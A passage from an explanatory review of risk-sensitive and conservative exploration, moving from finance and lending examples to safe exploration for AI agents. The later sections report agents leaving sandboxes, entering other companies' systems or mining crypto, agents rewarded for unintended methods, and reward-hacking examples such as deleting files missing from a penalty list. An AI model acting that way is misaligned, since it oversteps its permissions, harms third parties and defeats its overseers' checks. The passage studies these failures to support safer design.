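For bounded losses, a sharper analysis can come closer to 20. But markets occasionally produce extreme losses, and Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, prove that for such losses no method can avoid an error proportional to 1/α in the worst case. If the losses are so extreme that their variance is infinite, more data also helps less. In one case the theorem covers, halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. A single extreme observation can also make the riskier option look safer, even when the true difference between the options is clear.

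### A risk weight and a loss limit compared

An investor can also set a hard limit and stop for good once losses reach it. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, study a learner with a starting capital that must stop when the capital is gone. In their main example the capital is 9 and there are 20,000 rounds. Each round, the learner chooses one of three options:

- A wins 1 with probability 50% and loses 1 with probability 40%;
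- B wins 1 with probability 10% and loses 1 with probability 5%;
- C wins 1 with probability 40% and loses 1 with probability 60%.

Otherwise, the capital doesn't change. A has the highest average, 0.1 against 0.05 for B, but B is much less likely to exhaust the capital. For an investor who knows these odds, the standard formulas for random walks give approximately:

| Objective | Choice | Chance of ruin | Expected profit |
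|---|---|---|---|
| Mean–variance, ρ above 15 | always A | 13% | 1,730 |
| Mean–variance, ρ below 15 | always B | 0.2% | 1,000 |
| Profit under the loss limit | B until capital reaches 50, then A | 0.2% | 1,950 |

The third policy does best because its choices depend on the capital left. The mean–variance score doesn't include remaining capital, so an investor with 5,000 in reserve makes the same choice as one with 9. CVaR doesn't include it either. B has the best CVaR at every level between 5% and 85%. At exactly 5%, all three options tie, including C, because the worst twentieth of outcomes is a loss of 1 for each.

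A learner that doesn't know the odds faces a much higher risk. Riou and colleagues propose a family of policies that reserve a third of the capital for each of the three options and drop an option once it has lost its share. Ruin then requires all three to lose their shares, which has a probability of 0.8³ × 0.5³ × 1, or 6.4%. Their recommended algorithm starts this way and explores more as its capital grows. It was ruined in 4.5% of 200 simulated runs, compared with 10% for UCB and 30% for a form of Thompson sampling. Since 4.5% is only nine runs, the advantage over UCB is uncertain.

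Riou and colleagues also prove that for every policy, there are problems of this kind on which another policy would earn more, by an amount proportional to the length of the run. This is because early ruin forfeits all later profits. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) combines the two approaches by adding ruin avoidance to the objective, with an adjustable weight.

### Portfolios

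Portfolio selection is the usual financial example in this literature, but exploration matters less there than the papers suggest, since investors also see the returns of assets they didn't buy. The harder problem is that assets' average returns differ so little. If one fund beats another by an average of 0.02% a day, and the daily difference has a standard deviation of 1%, the investor needs about 10,000 trading days, or 40 years, of data for the average gap to be twice its standard error.

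*Conformal bandits* (Cuonzo and Deliu, 2025) addresses such small gaps. It replaces UCB's bounds on an average with a range that should contain an asset's next return with a chosen probability. The learner ranks assets by a blend of the range's upper and lower ends, and one setting adjusts the blend from full optimism to full pessimism. In the paper's portfolio application, the method achieved higher risk-adjusted returns when combined with a model of changing market conditions. The evaluation appears to be a backtest on market returns, not a trial with live money.

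*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) tests a learner that picks one of six stocks and must keep the probability of picking the worst one below a limit. The learner adds an allowance for estimation error to every risk estimate before choosing a policy. This test, too, appears to use recorded market data. The probability of picking the worst stock is a poor guide to losses, because even the worst stock may gain on a day when all six rise, and any pick loses money on a day when all six crash.

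### Lending

A lender has to explore because it can learn whether people repay only by lending to them. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows how much a lender's data can leave out, using historical records from LendingClub, an American online lender. In 2012 LendingClub received 390,644 applications and made 53,367 loans with a known outcome, of which 8,644 (16%) defaulted. About 46% of the applications had a credit score below the minimum of 660, and none of these led to a loan, so the records contain no direct evidence of how those applicants would have repaid.

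Lenders often try to infer whether a rejected applicant would have repaid by looking at similar applicants they accepted. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Crook and Banasik, which found that the assumption this inference requires holds only under narrow conditions. The paper contrasts lending with cryptocurrency trading, where a system can still observe the price after rejecting a trade.

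The alternative is to make some test loans. Suppose a lender earns $1,500 on each repaid loan and loses $6,000 on each default, so it breaks even at a default rate of 20%. It lends to 100 people below its cutoff. If their true default rate is 30%, it loses $75,000 on average, and the result is just precise enough to distinguish 30% from 20%. If the rate is 10%, it earns $75,000 and finds a new group of customers. A baseline constraint could cap the loss at a share of the lender's ordinary profits. But the cap would not protect the borrowers, about 30 of whom would default at the 30% rate and damage their credit records.

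A lender may learn nothing about an applicant's repayment even after offering a loan. In the theoretical model of *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025), applicants apply to two banks and usually take the cheaper loan, so the other bank never sees whether they repay. Applicants may also change their behaviour in response to the lending rule. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case where everyone the rule accepts has a good outcome, across a range of settings. A lender that learned only from accepted applicants would see no mistakes and have no reason to look for a better rule.

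### When the market changes

Maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth works for the coin bet because the odds never change. Market conditions can change, so a strategy can still satisfy a confidence bound computed from old data after it has stopped working.

Suppose a strategy has earned an average of 0.1% a day for ten years (2,500 trading days), with a daily standard deviation of 1%. A margin of two standard errors is 0.04%, so the lower bound on the average daily return is 0.06% and the strategy looks safely profitable. Then conditions change and it starts losing 0.1% a day. If the learner keeps averaging over the whole record, the lower bound stays above zero for about another five years. By then the typical investor has lost nearly three quarters of their capital. A longer good record would make the learner even slower to react.

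The learner can instead use only recent data. With a two-year window, the lower bound would typically fall below zero within about six weeks of the change. But the margin widens to 0.09%, so even while the strategy's true average return is 0.1% a day, chance would push the lower bound below zero about 40% of the time. With a one-year window, the margin is 0.13%, and the learner would usually reject the same strategy. The conflict between detecting changes quickly and having enough data is worse for tail risk, since two years of data contain only 25 days in the worst 5%.

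Theorems for dependent data don't remove the problem. Mulumudi and colleagues allow each day's loss to depend on earlier ones, with slightly less precise results, but they still assume that the overall pattern stays the same. Cuonzo and Deliu use a hidden Markov model, which infers from recent returns whether the market is in, say, a calm or a turbulent phase. The learner can then rely on data from similar periods, but this doesn't help in a crisis unlike any in the data. Lenders also have to wait years for loans to mature, so their newest complete records may come from a different economy.

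A limit on actual losses doesn't depend on a forecast, so it still works when the averages change. It can fail only if the investor can't get out in time. Someone who plans to sell after a 20% loss will lose 40% if the price falls that far overnight.

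## How does this bear on the safe-exploration problem in AI safety?

Safe exploration is also a standard problem in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm that their designers didn't intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) called it arguably the most studied of the problems it discussed. Its examples were mostly robots and industrial control systems. The problem now also arises for language-model agents, which choose actions such as running code, editing files or sending email.

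### The problem and its remedies in 2016

Amodei and colleagues begin by contrasting a video game, where a bad move loses some points, with a real helicopter, which can crash. Common methods such as ε-greedy and R-MAX do nothing to avoid such outcomes. A learner that follows one exploratory plan over many steps could do even more harm than one that acts at random.

But a little prior knowledge can often make exploration much safer. Someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. Designers can also program the helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid.

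The paper therefore proposes six more general remedies. Some already existed in 2016, such as the Mars rover that keeps a way back, and all six correspond to methods from earlier sections:

| Remedy | Methods that use it |
|---|---|
| Judge a policy by its bad outcomes as well as its average | Mean–variance, CVaR, limits on ruin |
| Start from demonstrations and limit departures from them | Baseline constraints |
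| Explore in a simulator first | Fallback policies trained in simulation |
| Explore freely only inside a region known to be safe | SafeOpt, SafeMDP |
| Allow only actions from which a trusted policy could recover | SOOPER |
| Ask a person about risky actions | Mentee and other mentor methods |

Amodei and colleagues foresaw two difficulties with the mentor methods: people can't check every action in time, and the agent has to judge for itself which ones are risky.

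Leike and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a small test of safe exploration. A simulated robot must cross an island to reach a goal, and it breaks if it enters the water. At every step it observes its distance from the nearest water, which it should keep above zero even while learning. Two neural-network learners, Rainbow and A2C, learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither algorithm had a way to use the distance signal.

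Researchers still use the island as a test, for example in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025). Newer methods that start from a safe fallback policy, such as SOOPER, do much better on harder tasks.

### Do sandboxes solve the problem?

Language-model agents explore by sampling. In a typical training run, the model attempts the same task several times with some randomness, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Most of this can happen in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a ruined file or a failed payment affects nobody. If mistakes there do no harm, only the final policy matters, and methods for limiting losses during learning seem unnecessary.

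For many tasks, training in simulation is largely a sound way to avoid the risks of exploration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that live databases, websites and financial services "cannot absorb the exploratory behavior of an agent under training". Skills learned in simulation can also transfer to real tasks. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language model simulates the environment by generating fictional facts, news articles and search results. Search agents trained entirely in these fictional worlds became significantly better at real searches.

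But a simulator can be wrong. *EnvSimBench* (2026) warns that when a language model simulates an environment inaccurately, the agent learns from false feedback. Even a small difference between training and test conditions can matter. In another test from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an agent had to cross a lava lake by a bridge, and after a million training steps the researchers moved the bridge by one cell. Both learners behaved erratically and sometimes ran straight at the lava. Those were small networks trained on a single map, and more varied training would probably have helped, but designers can vary only the conditions they think of. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) considers simulators indispensable because they make rare and dangerous events repeatable, and says the mistake is to forget which uncertainties a simulator has removed.

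An agent trained in a sandbox can also learn that harm has no consequences. Suppose an agent works on a disposable copy of a company's files, and its reward depends only on finishing the task. Deleting a folder that somebody needs then doesn't reduce the reward, and if it saves time, training will encourage it. The designers can add a penalty for such deletions, but first they have to know which folders would have mattered.

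Finally, mistakes in a sandbox are harmless only if their effects stay there. According to *Let It Flow* (2025) and Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (March 2026), an Alibaba-affiliated team found that ROME, an agent learning to use tools and run code, had taken unauthorised actions outside its sandbox that no task required. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI models left a test environment in July 2026 and entered other companies' systems, and that OpenAI later paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks.

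The July incident happened during an evaluation, so it was not a case of exploration in training, but OpenAI found a more relevant case when it reviewed its training. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, agents in one run increasingly turned to unintended methods when their usual tools were missing or broken, and sometimes received positive rewards for the results. OpenAI acknowledges that such rewards can reinforce the behaviour. Even if an agent first tries a forbidden method by chance, a reward makes it more likely to try again. Stronger containment would limit the effects of the behaviour during training, but the trained model would still have learned it.

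### Unsafe exploration, reward hacking and misaligned goals

That training run involved a faulty reward as well as exploration. Suppose a company trains an agent to free up disk space, with a reward for every gigabyte freed and a large penalty for losing a file that someone needs. The agent could delete needed files for quite different reasons:

- In unsafe exploration, it deletes a folder without knowing whether anyone needs it. Someone does, the agent receives the penalty, and it learns to avoid such folders.
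- In reward hacking, it discovers that the penalty covers only files on a certain list, and deletes needed files that are missing from the list. Its reward goes up.
- With a misaligned goal, it has come to pursue free space for its own sake, and deletes backups even when the user has asked only for a report on disk use.

Better information about consequences would prevent the first deletion, but it could make reward hacking worse, because the agent would know the gaps in the list more precisely. An agent with a misaligned goal might already know that the user wants to keep the backups.

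Leike and colleagues formally distinguish the first two. In the island test, the agent's reward is the same as the score its designers use to judge it. In their boat race, the two differ, because the boat should complete laps but can collect the same reward by moving back and forth over one tile. They point out that a reward-seeking agent has a reason to get better at avoiding the water, since a broken robot earns less, but has no reason to correct a faulty reward.

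Conservative exploration can therefore fail badly when the reward is faulty. Suppose the clinic's learner found a way to record a cure for a patient who was still ill. Each false cure would add 0.55 to its measured budget, compared with 0.05 for an average patient on the standard treatment. The constraint would then allow more experiments because the learner appeared to be doing well. A separate limit on harm would help only if it covered false records.

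### Staged environments and reversible actions

One response is to give agents access to the real world in stages. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing them first with synthetic websites, documents and emails that contain planted hazards, and then in a sandbox that imitates real services. It suggests using one sandbox to test whether the agent attempts unsafe actions by itself, and another to test whether someone can induce it to bypass its restrictions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* would gradually add noise, delays, other agents and changes that designers can't fully reset, before allowing limited use of a real system.

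This resembles how a phase I trial raises the dose. In both, the last steps have real consequences, and Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary.

Monitoring can stop an agent that misbehaves, though often only after it has acted. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that use roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity they watch. They are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This may be soon enough to end a bad training run, but it is too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database, which can take a second.

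Before taking such actions, a system has to consider whether it could undo the result. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4. R0 calls only read data. The agent can reverse R1 changes exactly, and R2 changes except for a small, accepted difference. Their default rules assign R3 to destructive changes inside a closed system. R4 includes any call the system doesn't recognise, and messages to outsiders, because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. Calls in R0 and R1 follow the user's existing permissions, while those in R2 to R4 need a person's approval.

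The classes apply Moldovan and Abbeel's idea of a way back to software tools, but it is hard to decide which class a tool belongs in. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI assistance. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher, meaning he judged the tools' actions harder to undo. Even a correct rating may depend on circumstances. One tool for saving changes in Git, a system that tracks versions of files, was rated R1, but the documented undo command didn't fully restore the earlier state when a merge was pending. Restoring an old copy of a file can also erase a colleague's later work.

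Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs, some of which contained attacks. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their system would have requested approval before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes data. It caught the 11 extra cases because it treats website visits as a possible way to leak data. In the 1,209 runs without attacks, it would have requested approval about 1.6 times per run, almost exactly as often as the simpler rule. The replay can't show how people would have responded to these requests, and it tested attacks on an older model, not exploration during training.

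Other projects try to prepare the undo step. The system in *POLAR* (2026) looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse a tool call, and Waghmare and Sufi report that it rejects calls that are not reversible enough. *Learning to Undo* (2025) combines an estimate of reversibility with a rollback step, and reports over 99% fewer catastrophic actions in its tests. But *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that designers can only partly roll back an agent's effects on the world, though they can always roll back its context by cutting text from it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and methods for undoing external effects, such as payments, were even rarer.

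### Learning rules from danger warnings

Approval rules require someone to know in advance what is dangerous. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested whether an agent can learn what is dangerous from very little feedback. The agent plans its actions, tries them, and receives an unexplained warning after each dangerous step. It then writes rules for itself and uses them in the next round. The model's parameters never change, so everything it has learned is in the written rules, which people can read.

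Gallego tried this for three rounds of three attempts each, in five environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median number of warnings in the final round was zero in every environment. In one environment, the agent worked out that certain cells were dangerous only when entered from the north. The method also eliminated warnings in five text-based scenarios, such as a database migration.

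Agents sometimes behaved unsafely even when there were no warnings. In an environment where a supervisor is sometimes absent, the median safety score was 25, while the safe route scores 41. The warning there signals only penalties that are missing from the visible reward, so it doesn't occur when the supervisor is present and the visible reward includes the penalty.

Gallego also concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe. The clearest evidence comes from the boat race, where Claude's median safety score was −10 when it reflected on reward alone and 20 when it didn't reflect at all. Results in the other environments are mixed, and in one of them reflecting on reward alone was enough to find the safe route. Each result comes from only three runs.

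When half of all safe steps triggered a false warning, the average score fell by 15%, though it fell by 59% in the environment with the absent supervisor. Gallego didn't test missed warnings, which would be worse because an agent can't write a rule about a danger it is never warned about. Even a perfect warning comes after the dangerous action, so this kind of learning should take place in a sandbox.

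### Training that gives weight to rare disasters

In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) study rare disasters in language-model agents, using harmless requests that occasionally hide a hazard. Checking first avoids the hazard but reduces the reward every time, so an agent that maximises average reward learns to skip the check.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task. In seven it acts at once and succeeds, for a reward of 1. In two it checks first, for a reward of 0.7. In the last it acts at once and destroys the user's data, for a reward of −1. A common training method called GRPO scores each attempt by

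zᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation,

where rᵢ is the reward. Attempts with positive scores become more likely and those with negative scores less likely. TAP, which stands for tail-aware post-training, turns these scores into

Aᵢ = 1 − G · e^(−2zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−2zⱼ),

where G is the number of attempts, here ten. The exponential puts most of the weight on the worst attempt:

| | GRPO score | TAP score |
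|---|---|---|
| Each immediate success | +0.44 | +0.99 |
| Each check | −0.07 | +0.97 |
| The disaster | −2.94 | −8.86 |
| All eight attempts that acted at once | +0.14 | −1.94 |

GRPO therefore slightly favours acting at once, even though one attempt in eight ended in disaster, while TAP favours checking.

Increasing the penalty has little effect on a disaster's score under GRPO, because it also increases the standard deviation by which GRPO divides scores. Making the penalty eight times as large changes the score only from −2.94 to −3.00. This is enough to make the example favour checking, but groups without a disaster still favour not checking. The same is true under TAP, so TAP needs disasters to occur often enough in training. Dong and colleagues made hazards appear in 40% of training episodes and reweighted the results to match the lower rate in actual use.

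The table shows how often agents caused harm in episodes that contained a hazard. SafeTask is the team's own set of 1,295 tasks, and CAPE-Bench is an adapted public test. The harm limit works like the Lagrangian methods described earlier.

| Test and model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with a harm limit | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTask, Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 66.5% |
| SafeTask, OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 97.2% | 81.6% |
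| SafeTask, Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 96.8% | 56.9% |
| CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B | 31.2% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| CAPE-Bench, OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 86.1% | 71.5% | 27.9% |
| CAPE-Bench, Gemma-3-4B | 50.6% | 98.6% | 67.6% | 25.4% |

Ordinary training made every agent more dangerous, while TAP made every agent safer than it had been before training. The TAP agents completed 94% to 99% of the hazard-free SafeTask episodes, so they hadn't just stopped acting, but they still caused harm in more than half of the hazardous ones. For OLMo, instructing the untrained model to check first did slightly better than TAP, at 80.0%. The models are small, so the results may not hold for the much larger ones that companies use.

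### What carries over from conservative exploration

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest case that these methods transfer to AI safety. Its method takes any safe policy as a reference and limits how far a new, untested policy may depart from it. The method uses data from the safe policy to set the limit, and provably keeps risk within a tolerance the user chooses. The guarantee holds with finite data and doesn't require a correct model of the environment, which avoids a major weakness of SafeOpt and SOOPER. In experiments, including question answering with language models, the new policies were safe from the start and could also improve performance.

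A company could do the same when it replaces one version of an agent with the next. The old version has a track record, like the clinic's standard treatment, and the new one could handle a small share of requests until its own record is good enough.

But the old version may not be safe. Before training, the agents in the SafeTask experiment caused harm in 79% to 92% of hazardous episodes. A rule requiring the new agent to do nearly as well as the old one would permit almost all of this harm. An agent that does nothing is a safer baseline, but it gives the learner no useful standard of performance.

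The harm can also be hard to observe. A company may never learn that an agent leaked a document, whereas the clinic knows whether a patient was cured. If a tool's draft rating and its reviewer agree only half the time on whether people can undo the tool's effects, a formula that adds up such harms has little reliable data to use.

Confidence bounds are also a problem because they need many comparable trials. If an agent has taken some kind of action n times without an accident, the 95% upper bound on its accident rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 independent trials without an accident. Developers can run that many in a sandbox, but the results establish the accident rate only in the sandbox. Each round of training also changes the agent, so the earlier trials describe a different policy. A capable agent may also find a way around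 a limit, and training may reward it for doing so, whereas the arms in a bandit problem stay the same whatever limits the learner faces.

How much carries over therefore depends on the task. An agent that answers routine refund requests handles thousands of similar cases, staff can check a sample of them, and the company can usually correct a wrong refund. Baseline constraints and the method by Prinster and colleagues suit this task well. An agent that administers a company's servers constantly faces new situations, and one bad command can do permanent damage. Its designers can still measure harm separately from reward, require approval for irreversible actions and provide a safe fallback, but they can't derive a meaningful probability of safety from the theorems.
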